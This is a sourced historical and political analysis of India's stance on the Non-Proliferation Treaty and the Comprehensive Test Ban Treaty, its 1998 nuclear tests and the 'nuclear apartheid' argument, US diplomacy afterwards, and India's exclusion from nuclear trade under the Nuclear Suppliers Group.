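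The nuclear-weapon states wanted more than a narrow majority for the extension, so they accepted principles that South Africa had first proposed. *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Mistry, 1998) describes these as politically but not legally binding. They called for a comprehensive test ban "no later than 1996", an early ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals, with elimination as the ultimate goal. The members also agreed to stricter reviews of the treaty. *Nearing a Fork in the Road* (Graham and Shaw, 1998) quotes the conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala, who said the extension was not a "carte blanche" for the five to keep their monopoly forever.

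India had not attended the conference, even as an observer. Its officials and analysts had expected a 25-year renewal and were shocked at how easily the members made the treaty permanent. In October Prime Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao complained that the members had extended the treaty "without even obtaining an expression of intent" to abolish nuclear weapons. He was wrong, since the conference's principles contained one, though it set no date.

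Arundhati Ghose, who led India's delegation in Geneva in 1996, said that the indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 sought to legitimize the five arsenals forever. She pointed out that nuclear-weapon states had since told the International Court of Justice that the treaty gave them a right to possess the weapons and even to use them. But the court's advisory opinion of July 1996 found that they had to bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion. The extension made the treaty's division of states permanent without giving the five a permanent right to nuclear weapons.

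### India's terms in Geneva

India could fairly claim to have started the campaign for a test ban. Nehru made his 1954 proposal a month after an American hydrogen bomb test exposed a Japanese fishing boat to radiation. In 1993 India joined the United States and more than 100 other countries in sponsoring the General Assembly resolution that called for a treaty. Talks opened in Geneva in January 1994 in the Conference on Disarmament, which succeeded the Eighteen-Nation Committee and decides by consensus.

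At first India asked for a permanent ban on every nuclear explosion, however small. Indonesia, Iran and Nigeria wanted the treaty to cover more than explosions, but India did not ask for a ban on laboratory work. Nor did it make its signature depend on disarmament. In September 1994 its ambassador said that countries "key to the success" of the treaty should have to ratify it before it took effect. India was one of those countries, and Mistry infers that it expected to sign.

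The extension did not immediately end India's support for a test ban. The Rajya Sabha's *Calling Attention to the Matter of Urgent Public Importance* (1995) records that on 17 May 1995 an opposition member of India's upper house complained that the nuclear monopoly had become a duopoly and then an oligopoly. The foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, replied that India should work for a universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable test ban. When a member asked about simulated tests, Mukherjee said he thought the treaty would cover them.

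India then added two demands. In June 1995 it proposed widening the ban to cover experiments short of a nuclear explosion. As Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT* explains, India wanted the word "explosion" dropped so that the treaty would also forbid laboratory tests and computer simulation. In January 1996 India asked for a commitment to eliminate all nuclear weapons by a set date.

The negotiators gave India part of what it wanted. The preamble to the draft of 28 May 1996 stated that ending explosions would constrain the improvement of nuclear weapons and end the development of advanced new types. Mistry traces this wording largely to Indian statements in March. In late June thirteen non-aligned countries asked for a reference to negotiations on eliminating nuclear weapons in phases, with agreed time-frames, but the United States, Britain and France refused. John Holum, director of the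 American arms control agency, had said in January that making one goal hostage to another was "a sure way to fail at both".

Ghose rejected the draft on 20 June, in a speech summarized in the United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996). She said India could not accept that some countries might legitimately rely on nuclear weapons for their security while denying others that right. She added that India's neighbours were continuing their weapons programmes, openly or in secret, and that India would accept no restraint on its own capability while other countries refused to eliminate theirs. In March, India had told the same conference that it did not consider nuclear weapons essential to its security. An election followed, and a weak coalition, the United Front, took office on 1 June.

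Two months later Ghose described the disarmament demand more flexibly. She said India had not wanted a specific timetable, only a commitment in the body of the treaty to negotiate elimination "within a reasonable span of time". Such a commitment resembled the promise in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had dismissed in 1968 as having no sanction behind it.

### The list of 44 states

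The negotiators also had to decide which countries must ratify the treaty before it took effect. Britain, Russia and China, supported by Pakistan and Egypt, wanted to require ratification by the five nuclear-weapon states and the three "threshold" states, India, Pakistan and Israel. The threshold states were outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and either had nuclear weapons or could soon build them. Pakistan argued that no country could accept a ban that its rival was free to ignore. The United States, Japan, Canada and most European and non-aligned members preferred a looser rule. On 20 June Mexico's delegate, Antonio de Icaza, reported a warning from non-governmental organizations that a single state could delay the treaty for reasons unrelated to it.

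The draft of 28 May required ratification by 37 states, including India, that hosted certain monitoring stations. In her speech of 20 June Ghose objected to any wording that affected India's right to decide for itself. Six days later India withdrew its stations from the monitoring network, which would have taken it off the list. On 28 June the chairman of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, issued a new draft that instead required ratification by the 44 members of the conference that had nuclear reactors. These also included India, which could not easily remove itself from the new list.

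India proposed that the treaty take effect after any 65 ratifications, the same rule as in the ban on chemical weapons. The Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1996) records Ghose's protest on 20 August that the draft's entry-into-force clause denied a sovereign country its "right of voluntary consent". This was legally wrong, because a treaty cannot bind a country that does not join it, and Ramaker had formally said so. India also suspected that the clause might permit sanctions. The American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, wrote that his government did not read it that way, but India's foreign minister, Inder Gujral, replied that one country's assurance could not settle the meaning of a multilateral treaty.

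India had better grounds for saying that the entry-into-force clause was aimed at it and that the negotiators had treated it unequally. Britain openly wanted the treaty to take effect only after every country that might test had ratified it. The negotiators told India that they could not reopen the text, yet in July they changed the rules on inspections to satisfy China.

The clause probably led India to block the treaty instead of standing aside. It did not cause India's refusal, which Ghose had announced eight days earlier. India's ambassador in New York, Prakash Shah, later said that without the clause India would have let the text go forward. India's withdrawal of its monitoring stations supports his account, because India would have had no reason to take itself off a list that gave it a veto if it had wanted to wreck the treaty.

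The clause also made the refusal harder to reverse. Mistry found that the Indian press had paid only moderate attention to the security argument of 20 June, but that the sovereignty argument produced the most intense rhetoric of the dispute. The minority government gained support at home by resisting what looked like foreign coercion. Supporters of a looser rule had hoped that India might join once the controversy died down. They may have been too optimistic, since almost thirty years of pressure had not brought India into the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

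On 20 August Ghose told the conference that India would not let it send the text to the General Assembly in any form. Two days later Australia submitted the text to the Assembly directly, and on 10 September the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions. Only Bhutan and Libya voted with India. Ghose, who in June had refused the treaty "in its present form", now said that India would "never sign this unequal Treaty, not now, not later".

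### What laboratory work could replace

Ghose argued that the five could give up test explosions because they had other ways to improve their weapons. In a subcritical test, engineers compress nuclear material with chemical explosives, without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, and measure how it behaves. Computer models can then predict how a whole weapon would perform, and they work best for states with long test records. Scientists can also use powerful lasers to ignite tiny amounts of fusion fuel. Ghose said these methods would lead to "fourth-generation nuclear weapons".

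American policy gave her argument some support. In August 1995 President Clinton gave up the right to hold very small nuclear tests after scientists reported that tests below a kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) did little to keep the American arsenal reliable. Holum answered the wider charge by saying that maintaining old designs was very different from developing new ones with confidence. He thought the ban would severely constrain or end work on weapons such as an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion.

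Ghose overstated the case when she argued that the nuclear powers no longer needed underground explosions to develop new weapons in 1996, just as they had no longer needed atmospheric tests in 1963. If that had been true of all five, they would have given up testing more easily. Britain and France wanted to allow occasional safety tests, Russia wanted to permit explosions of up to ten tons, and China wanted an exemption for peaceful explosions.

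The wider ban India wanted would have been very hard to enforce. Inspectors would have had to watch laboratories and test sites around the clock, which most governments would not have allowed. India had asked for an "effective and verifiable" treaty in 1993, but by 1996 it argued that the limits of verification were no reason to narrow the ban.

The test ban burdened some latecomers, though not most, more than the established powers. Non-nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty had already renounced nuclear explosions, so the ban mainly added a burden for the three threshold states. A country can build a simple fission bomb without testing it but needs tests to be confident of more advanced designs, and India had tested only once. Inter Press Service reported in September 1996 that India and Pakistan were each thought to have at least a dozen warheads. India could have kept such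 weapons under the ban, but would have struggled to develop a reliable hydrogen bomb.

The Indian political scientist Kanti Bajpai nevertheless thought the treaty served his country's interests. In a 1998 interview with the novelist Amitav Ghosh, published as *The Pralay Mythology*, he argued that the treaty would have stopped China from improving its weapons through tests and Pakistan from testing at all, while India already had a proven design from 1974. India's advantage over Pakistan was probably smaller than he supposed, because American intelligence believed that China had given Pakistan a bomb design. Still, the ban could have restrained the two countries India feared most, even though it would have left India far behind the five nuclear powers.

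### The test preparations of 1995

On 15 December 1995 the *New York Times* reported that India was preparing for a nuclear test. The Indian government denied it, but Mistry writes that there was activity around the site of the 1974 explosion in the Rajasthan desert. In Geneva the following month, according to the Acronym Institute, Ghose joked about the rumours by calling 1996 "a testing time for all of us". Mistry names the threat of sanctions as one reason India did not test, and thinks India may also have meant the preparations to warn other governments against pressing it too hard.

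India's opponents said that it was protecting its option to test. RFE/RL (1996) reported that the American negotiator Stephen Ledogar called India "insincere". Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, called the demand for a disarmament timetable "a transparent device" to avoid a test ban. He also said, correctly, that India had not insisted on a timetable when it sponsored the 1993 resolution. Both men had an interest in discrediting India.

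Bajpai, who had no such interest, reached a similar view. He recalled that the foreign secretary, J. N. Dixit, had told him and others that a treaty was at least a decade away. If so, India would have given up almost nothing by supporting one. Bajpai concluded that India wanted to test and so never intended to join. But he was speaking three months after India's 1998 tests, and his evidence about 1995 consisted of reported satellite sightings and rumours in Delhi.

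The preparations show that some part of the government wanted to keep the option of testing open while India's diplomats were calling for a ban on even laboratory tests. They do not prove that India had already decided to refuse the treaty, because it could have tested first and signed afterwards, as France and China did.

Mistry attributes the change mainly to domestic politics. He thinks India could have signed in 1994 or early 1995, when the government had a majority and no imminent election. By early 1996 the ruling Congress party could not risk looking weak, and the coalition that followed was too fragile to defend an unpopular treaty. A 1994 poll suggests that the disarmament demand mattered to some Indians. Of the educated elite polled, 57 per cent wanted India neither to build an arsenal nor to give up the option of building one. More than half of that group would have given up the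 option if the nuclear powers had agreed to disarm by a set date.

Domestic politics explains the timing well, but India's later conduct suggests that it refused the treaty more because it still wanted to test than because the treaty set no timetable for disarmament. After testing in May 1998, India said it would consider accepting parts of the treaty, though the nuclear powers had still set no date for disarmament. Other governments had shared India's complaint and voted for the treaty anyway. Egypt told the UN General Assembly (1996) that the text lacked a commitment to nuclear disarmament but was a limited step towards it. But Egypt had already renounced nuclear weapons, so it was giving up much less than India would have.

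### The treaty thirty years later

The treaty is still not in force. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing, so India's alone would not be enough. The clause gave the same veto to every country on the list, including the United States, whose Senate voted against ratification in October 1999. Of the five governments that insisted on ratification by all the nuclear-capable states, only Britain is still a full party.

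## India's 1998 tests and the "nuclear apartheid" argument

On 11 May 1998, twenty months after the General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, India exploded three nuclear devices under the Rajasthan desert at Pokhran. Two days later it exploded two more, each below a kiloton. India's opponents in Geneva had said that it wanted to test. Indian scientists said the first three devices included a hydrogen bomb, but foreign seismologists doubted that it had worked as designed. Pakistan held its own tests on 28 and 30 May.

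The government that ordered the tests had taken office only in March. It was a 13-party coalition led by the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist successor to the Jana Sangh, with Atal Bihari Vajpayee as prime minister. In its manifesto the BJP had promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", without explaining what "induct" meant. Karp (1998), in *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence*, thinks the cabinet probably authorized the tests within days of the election. If so, it was not reacting to the new long-range missile that Pakistan launched on 6 April. The engineers needed little time because they reused the facilities they had prepared for the cancelled tests of 1995.

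### Jaswant Singh's argument

That autumn Jaswant Singh (1998), Vajpayee's adviser on defence and foreign affairs, made the fullest public case for the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, an article in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. Much of the article was about fairness.

Singh argues that because the security interests of all nations are equal and legitimate, governments must choose between disarmament for everyone and equal security for everyone. India had asked for disarmament for decades. He lists its proposals, including a test ban in 1954, a treaty against the use of nuclear weapons in 1978 and a programme of phased elimination in 1988, and notes that the nuclear powers rejected most of them. His account of this record is accurate, although by 1996 India was refusing the test ban it had been the first to propose.

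Singh then argues that the indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 left India no choice. He writes that India could have kept an undeclared weapons option "in a world where nuclear weapons had not been formally legitimized", but that the extension had legitimized five arsenals "in perpetuity". This overstates what the extension did. Some of the evidence against his claim is in the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion, which Singh praises and which drew a duty to disarm from Article VI of the same treaty.

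The dates are a bigger problem for his argument. *From Existential to Minimum Deterrence* (Kampani, 1998) used information that came out after the tests to show that India had been building weapons for years. Its scientists were making plutonium cores soon after the 1974 explosion. India planned further tests in the early 1980s but did not hold them. In 1988 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi authorized the scientists to turn their devices into usable weapons, and by 1990 India had a small secret arsenal that aircraft could deliver. Kampani admits that some of this comes from officials who wanted the tests to look like a continuation of old policy, but he found that other sources, including intelligence leaks, tended to support it. The 1995 extension can therefore explain at most why India stopped hiding the bomb, not why it had one.

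Singh next argues that India faced a threat from two neighbours. China had nuclear weapons and had helped Pakistan to get them, in what he calls a flagrant violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Washington had been unable or unwilling to stop it. China did help Pakistan, but Singh is wrong to claim that India is the only country "sandwiched between two nuclear weapons powers". Mongolia and Kazakhstan both lie between Russia and China, and Kazakhstan had recently given up the Soviet weapons left on its soil. India's fears still had a better basis than theirs, because India had fought wars with both its neighbours and neither of them had.

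India also had no protector. In Singh's account, four nuclear powers protect the countries "from Vancouver to Vladivostok", and the American nuclear umbrella covers the Americas, Japan, South Korea and Australasia. Only Africa and southern Asia have no nuclear guarantee. Singh calls these different standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid", the only time he uses the phrase after the title.

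Singh had a point, since India had asked for a joint guarantee in the 1960s and had received only a weak Security Council resolution. But he greatly overstates how many countries were under a nuclear umbrella. NATO promised partners such as Ukraine consultation, not nuclear protection. Washington had suspended its security obligations to New Zealand in 1986 in a dispute over visits by nuclear-armed ships. Latin American governments relied less on American bombs than on their own treaty banning nuclear weapons from the region. African governments, which Singh places beside India in the unprotected part of the world, had signed a similar treaty in 1996, so having no protector evidently did not compel a government to build a bomb.

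Singh concludes from these premises that India had a right to deter. "If deterrence works in the West", he asks, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" The question is fair to put to a government that relies on nuclear weapons and calls India's irresponsible. It is weaker as an argument for the tests, because it assumes that deterrence works, which Indian governments had long denied.

India and Pakistan came close to war in 1986–87 and again in 1990. By the mid-1990s, according to Karp, strategists in Delhi had come to describe both crises as successes for deterrence. The crises had made the Indians more confident, even though the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the Americans and Soviets. Karp thinks the role of nuclear weapons in the South Asian crises was obscure and probably exaggerated. If he is right, they were poor evidence that deterrence would work between two countries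 that shared a border and were still in dispute over Kashmir.

### The comparison with apartheid

The phrase "nuclear apartheid" was thirty years old when Singh used it. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Is "It's Not Fair" a Childish Response to Being Denied Nuclear Weapons* suggests that he may have been the first to apply it to weapons, but Perkovich (1998), in *Think Again*, traces it to Indian officials of the late 1960s. In 1967 V. C. Trivedi said that India could tolerate a "nuclear weapons apartheid" but not an "atomic" one in civil technology, which confirms that the phrase was applied to weapons before Singh. Singh was therefore protesting against the inequality that Trivedi had said India could tolerate.

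Iranian officials later returned to a meaning close to Trivedi's. In 2005 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad used "nuclear apartheid" to describe a world in which some countries had a right to nuclear fuel and sold it to others at ten times its value.

The comparison carried particular weight because India had cut off trade with South Africa in 1946 over its treatment of Indians. Under apartheid, the South African state assigned every person to a racial group and gave each group different rights. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also sorts its members by something they cannot change, whether they had tested a bomb before 1967, and the governments that did most to write it are in the privileged group.

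The treaty otherwise differs from apartheid. Black South Africans did not consent to apartheid and could not leave it, whereas governments choose to join the treaty and may withdraw. India had not joined and was not subject to its rules. Members without the bomb also benefit from the same restraint by their neighbours. The treaty does not divide countries by race, since it allows China to have nuclear weapons but not Germany or Italy.

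South Africa is the most awkward case for Singh's "nuclear apartheid" argument. Its white-minority government built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. Graham and Shaw recall that Nelson Mandela's government, the first that black South Africans had helped to elect, then led many African countries into the coalition that made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent.

The "nuclear apartheid" analogy is poor, but it can still have political force. Perkovich quotes a BJP spokesman who said in 1993 that Indians did not want to be "treated as oriental blackies" and that the bomb would give them "prestige, power, standing". Perkovich writes that one need not agree with such arguments about racism to recognize their power in former colonies.

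The political scientist Shampa Biswas, who has studied this use of race as a political resource, argues that the phrase "nuclear apartheid" describes a real hierarchy among states. But she argues that it also allowed the BJP to speak abroad for a single wronged people while it was sharpening the division between Hindus and Muslims at home. Biswas shares much of Singh's complaint, and her book *Nuclear Desire* (2014) criticizes the unequal nuclear order, but she calls herself a nuclear abolitionist and rejects his remedy.

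### What unequal rules justify

People who agree that the rules are unequal can want different things, as African writers already had. Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, held that nuclear weapons were too dangerous for any purpose, even deterrence, because a threat of violence is itself violence. The Kenyan political scientist Ali Mazrui also wanted abolition but thought that the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries might frighten the great powers into it. The Mail & Guardian calls these positions "abolish to abolish" and "proliferate to abolish". When China tested its first bomb in 1964, it made an argument much like Mazrui's.

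Singh moves between these positions. He says that India still wants nuclear weapons abolished, but he also demands equal security while some countries keep them. Taken literally, that demand would let any threatened country build a bomb. Singh does not accept this either. He complains of nuclear and missile proliferation in the Gulf, and he offers to join a treaty ending the production of material for new weapons, which would make it harder for other countries to follow India.

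A narrower principle might rescue Singh's argument, namely that as long as the five keep their weapons, a country may build its own if it faces a nuclear-armed enemy and has no nuclear-armed ally. This would cover India, but also Pakistan. A critic of the tests pointed out in Pravada's *Nuclear Weapons and Security* that Indian strategists said they had to match China, and Pakistan could say with equal justice that it had to match India. In 1998 the principle would also have covered Iraq and Iran, which both had reason to fear the United States. Singh could not have defended it in Washington, and there is no sign that his government wanted to.

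In practice, India wanted recognition as a nuclear power. The last part of Singh's article is headed "Join the Club". Kampani found that after the tests India was willing to set its disarmament agenda aside and join the non-proliferation system in exchange for tacit recognition of its weapons. Graham and Shaw quote Jasjit Singh, who directed the defence institute IDSA, saying that India could now be "somewhat more relaxed about the need for universal disarmament". The journalist C. Raja Mohan said that "all that baggage of universal disarmament" was gone. Vajpayee maintained that nuclear status would help India to pursue disarmament with more vigour, but India's demand for recognition is hard to reconcile with its call for all nuclear weapons to be abolished.

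### Vajpayee's letter to Clinton

In a letter to President Clinton on the day of the first tests, Vajpayee explained them by pointing to "an overt nuclear weapon state on our borders" that had attacked India in 1962 and, he said, had helped "another neighbour of ours" to become a covert one. He clearly meant China and Pakistan, though he named neither. The letter did not mention apartheid, and it touched on discrimination only in passing, when Vajpayee said that India would take part in "non-discriminatory and verifiable" disarmament.

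American officials leaked the letter, and it set off a public quarrel with Beijing. According to Outlook India's *Rogue Letter*, nobody had consulted India's foreign secretary about it. One of his predecessors, J. N. Dixit, thought the letter should not have mentioned China. Another, Muchkund Dubey, thought it necessary to say that China was a threat but wished Vajpayee had used more diplomatic language.

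The letter, like the article, was written for a particular audience, so it cannot simply be taken as a statement of India's true reason for testing. An American president was more likely to sympathize with fear of China than with a complaint about American privileges. The government also raised the treaty from early on. In an official statement after the tests, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, it called national security its touchstone and complained that the treaty's 1995 extension had perpetuated the weapons of five countries. Singh reused several of these sentences almost word for word. By September Vajpayee was giving both reasons, telling the Asia Society in New York that India had tested for national security and as a challenge to "the practitioners of nuclear apartheid", as quoted in Rediff's *Vajpayee blasts P-5 for enforcing nuclear hegemony*.

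Indian opponents of the bomb used the letter against those who defended the bomb on principle. Himal Southasian's *Doomsday clock* dismissed the idea that India was fighting nuclear apartheid with an "anti-imperialist" bomb. It argued that Vajpayee's real reasons were regional and rather demeaning, and called the letter a "crude anti-China come-hither gesture" to Washington. It also objected that India had proposed to work for disarmament with the United States, of all countries, and had adopted the doctrine of deterrence that its own governments used to call "abhorrent". The last criticism is the hardest to answer, because India had said for thirty years that the nuclear powers' reasoning was wrong, and Singh was now asking why India should not reason as they did.

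### Security, votes and laboratories

The security explanation is weaker than Vajpayee and Singh made it sound. Kampani points out that relations with China had been improving for a decade. The two governments had agreed to set aside their border dispute, China had stopped supporting insurgents in north-eastern India, and the Indian army had been able to move some of its mountain divisions elsewhere. In 1996 the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, publicly advised Pakistan to settle the Kashmir question with India bilaterally. Karp adds that China had recently abandoned the only missile it was designing specifically to use against India. Vajpayee's two immediate predecessors both said India had faced no new threat when they left office, although as political opponents of the BJP they had reason to say so.

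China and Pakistan may have posed a threat, but India already had a secret arsenal to deter them, so fear of them doesn't explain why it needed to test in May 1998.

Kampani attributes the decision to test to four pressures inside India. The BJP wanted a strong national state and saw the bomb as a symbol of one. It also needed votes, and because its coalition partners would not accept its religious programme, nuclear nationalism gave it another way to stand out from its rivals. In early polls, more than 90 per cent of respondents approved of the tests, though the pollsters had asked only people in the four largest cities. The home minister, L. K. Advani, admitted that the tests were the party's only achievement in its first hundred days.

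India's scientists had their own reasons for wanting the tests. Nuclear engineers had promised 10,000 megawatts of power by 1980, but in 1998 their plants supplied 1,800, about two per cent of the country's electricity. The military laboratories were years late with a tank, a fighter aircraft and a nuclear submarine. A weapons programme restored the prestige of both establishments, and their budgets rose sharply. Older weapons designers were also retiring, and their successors needed tested designs to build on.

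Singh denied that domestic politics had anything to do with the tests. He argued that one simple low-yield device would have been enough to win votes, whereas India had tested a whole range of technologies. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of electioneering, but it doesn't refute Kampani's point about the scientists, who were most interested in testing the whole range.

The clearest link between the treaties and the decision to test is the reasoning of the strategists who lobbied for it. After 1995 and 1996, Kampani writes, they argued that India had to test before it lost the political opportunity for good. They also thought that an openly nuclear India could negotiate with Washington, accepting limits on its weapons in return for recognition and an end to restrictions on technology. The treaties therefore affected India's conduct chiefly because they were getting stronger. An equal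 test ban would have put the same pressure on a government that wanted to keep its option to test.

Kampani probably gives the BJP too much credit or blame for the tests. The Congress government had come close to testing in 1995. Karp thinks the consensus for testing was so strong by 1998 that another government might well have tested sooner or later.

Perkovich agrees that politics and pride mattered more than security in India, as he thinks they had in France and Britain, but he gives the complaint about inequality a larger role. Nothing in politics, he writes, "animates people as much as perceived inequity and unfairness". Even if the complaint was not the cabinet's motive, it made the tests popular and made it politically risky for any Indian politician to accept the existing treaties. Perkovich therefore concludes that India and Pakistan, like the five established powers, will not give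 up their weapons without equity.

### The American reply

Thomas Graham led the American effort to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995, yet he and Shaw concede Singh's main premise. They accept that the nuclear-weapon states have in some senses used the treaty to perpetuate a double standard, and that Vajpayee "had a point" when he called this unstable. They also suggest that the United States taught India to value the bomb by sending a nuclear-capable naval group into the Bay of Bengal during the 1971 war. They want the five nuclear-weapon states to make deep cuts in their arsenals and promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

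They reject the conclusion Singh draws from the double standard. They argue that each new nuclear power raises the political value of the weapons and makes abolition harder, so a country that objects to the privilege should not try to acquire it. They also deny that the treaty had punished India for its restraint. In their view, India could have gained international standing as South Africa and Brazil had, by giving up nuclear weapons or the option of building them.

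This is a good answer to India's demand for prestige but a weaker one on security, because neither South Africa nor Brazil had fought a war with a neighbour that now had the bomb. They borrow a better argument about security from Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the American ambassador in Delhi in 1974. Moynihan told Indira Gandhi that India had made a huge mistake, because it dominated South Asia with conventional forces and would lose much of that advantage once Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Pakistan already had them by 1998, so India's tests did not create this parity but gave Pakistan an occasion to demonstrate it.

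### Condemnation, sanctions and fourteen meetings

On 6 June 1998 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1172, which condemned both countries' tests and demanded that they conduct no more. It also recalled that under the Non-Proliferation Treaty neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state. Indians could reasonably object that all five permanent members had nuclear weapons, and that two of them, China and France, had tested theirs as recently as 1996. But Brazil, Costa Rica, Kenya and Sweden, which had no nuclear weapons, also voted for the resolution.

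American law required sanctions, and more than a dozen other countries took measures of their own. Japan suspended its aid loans until 2001. Washington soon began making exceptions to its sanctions, and the diplomatic damage was more visible at first. Many in Delhi had hoped that nuclear status would help India win a permanent seat on the Security Council, but John Holum, by then an under secretary of state, said that the door was "locked, bolted and barred". The Indian journalist Praful Bidwai, whom Graham and Shaw quote, complained that a once broad foreign policy had shrunk to damage control.

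Washington also opened talks, in which Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, met Jaswant Singh fourteen times in seven countries over two and a half years. "The Lost Half Century" (Brookings, 2004), the opening chapter of Talbott's memoir, describes the disagreement fairly. Americans feared that if India felt it had to have a bomb, other countries would conclude that they must have one too. Indians asked why five countries should have a recognized right to nuclear weapons when India did not. Talbott admits that his government tried to "finesse that question" by offering a compromise in which India would limit its arsenal and Washington would limit the harm it did to their relations.

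A declassified draft of August 1998, Talbott (1998), in *Letter, Strobe Talbott to Jaswant Singh (Draft)*, sets out the American terms:

- India would sign and ratify the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by September 1999.
- It would stop producing nuclear material for weapons while governments negotiated a treaty on the subject.
- It would limit itself to two types of nuclear-capable missile, and keep its warheads apart from its missiles and aircraft.
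- It would adopt the rules of the export control groups, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and stop trying to "de-legitimize" them.

Talbott did not ask India to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty for the time being, although he told Singh that there was strong support in Congress for demanding it. Three months after the tests, Washington was in practice bargaining over the size and readiness of India's arsenal, no longer over its existence. The last of the four terms also shows that American officials took the monopoly charge seriously as a political weapon. Talbott complained that India had sided with countries that wanted to weaken export controls for reasons of their own.

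He was less patient in private. In a document quoted in The Diplomat's *Behind the Scenes of US Nuclear Diplomacy With India* (2024), he reported that the Indians were "by far the tougher nut to crack". Pakistan welcomed outside involvement in South Asian disputes, but India resisted it except "on terms so broad and global as to be meaningless". A demand for universal disarmament was useful in this way, since it let a government put off discussing its own weapons until everyone else discussed theirs.

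Talbott concedes that Singh came closer to his objective than Talbott did to his own. Talbott thought India's strategy was to wait until the Americans tired of objecting and accepted a nuclear-armed India as a responsible power. India kept to the testing moratorium it had announced in May 1998, but it did not sign the test ban or stop producing material for weapons.

The talks did build some trust. When Indian and Pakistani troops fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in the summer of 1999, Vajpayee let Clinton play a decisive part in ending the conflict, which Talbott believes could have become a nuclear war. The fighting was also an early test of Singh's claim that deterrence would work in South Asia as it had in the West. Nuclear weapons had not prevented the fighting, although the two countries avoided a wider war.

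Talbott had told Singh in his draft of August 1998 that Clinton's planned visit to India depended on decisive progress on all four terms. Clinton went in March 2000 without that progress. In a *Washington Times* article published during the trip, he wrote that he hoped Indians and Pakistanis would ask themselves, "Are they safer today than before they tested nuclear weapons?", according to the Acronym Institute's *President Clinton's Visit to South Asia* (2000).

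## India's exclusion from nuclear trade and its 2008 exemption

India set off its first nuclear explosion on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor called CIRUS. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States its heavy water, under contracts that limited both to peaceful use. In 1970 American officials, who suspected India's plans, had warned it in writing that using American supplies in an explosive would break the terms of sale. India maintained, as it had in 1968, that a peaceful nuclear explosive was not a weapon. Weiss quotes Raja Ramanna, one of the bomb's designers, who conceded in 1997 that "the test was not all that peaceful".

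India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the explosion did not violate it. But the explosion showed exporters that a buyer could use a reactor sold for research to make a bomb and still claim to have kept its word.

### A club of exporters

A committee of exporters had already listed equipment that its members should sell only under safeguards. The list left out technology, such as designs and know-how, and France did not belong to the committee. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how Kissinger, the American secretary of state, arranged secret talks among a few leading suppliers instead of a large public conference. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada, West Germany and Japan founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975.

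French officials had hesitated because they feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear "haves". They did not want other governments to accuse them of ganging up on countries outside the treaty, which France had refused to sign. Kissinger won them over by promising that the group would decide everything by consensus, which gave every later member a veto too.

Each member applies the group's guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own export controls. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, the first part of the guidelines covers nuclear material, reactors, and equipment for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. The second part, added in 1992 after the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme, covers industrial goods that can also help make a bomb, such as lasers and machine tools. VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025) explains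 that buyers must also physically protect nuclear material and attach the same conditions to anything they re-export.

At first, the Nuclear Suppliers Group required safeguards only on what a buyer bought. At a meeting in Warsaw in 1992, it decided that non-nuclear-weapon states must accept safeguards on all their present and future nuclear activities to buy from its members. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* lists two exceptions, for supplies essential to the safety of existing plants and for contracts signed by 3 April 1992. Russia built two large reactors for India at Kudankulam under a 1988 agreement.

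The treaty's cut-off date made India a non-nuclear-weapon state, so it could meet the new condition only by giving up its weapons programme. The United States had imposed the same condition on its own exports in 1978. India had then bought fuel from other countries for its American-built power station at Tarapur, occasionally with the State Department's help, but the Warsaw decision closed most of that market as well.

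### The fuel shortage

Most of India's power reactors were heavy-water reactors that ran on natural uranium, nearly all of which now had to come from Indian mines. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Performance Audit on Management of fuel for Pressurised Heavy Water Reactors* (2008) found that these reactors had operated at 80 per cent of capacity in 2002–03 but at only 50 per cent in 2007–08, for lack of fuel. Their combined annual output fell from 16.8 to 14.4 billion kilowatt-hours, even though India had added reactors. The auditor put the total loss at 21.8 billion kilowatt-hours, about a year and a half of production at the 2007–08 rate.

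The auditor blamed the fuel shortage on the atomic energy department, not the exporters. India's reserves could have fuelled 10,000 megawatts of these reactors, nearly three times its existing capacity, for 40 years. But the department had been slow to open mines and had left more than 93,000 tonnes of ore waiting for processing. It had also sought approval for four new reactors while knowing that fuel was running short. The government gave the lower house of parliament a similar explanation in the Lok Sabha's *Shortage of Fuel for Atomic Plants* (2009), which attributed the mining delays to local and environmental problems.

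Still, India could not make up for its shortage of mined uranium by buying more, as most countries can. Within months of the 2008 exemption, it received 300 tonnes from France and 60 from Russia. The average output of its nuclear plants rose from 50 per cent of capacity in 2008–09 to 61 per cent the next year. In the Lok Sabha's *PLF of Nuclear Power Generation* (2010), the government credited the rise to both imports and domestic supply.

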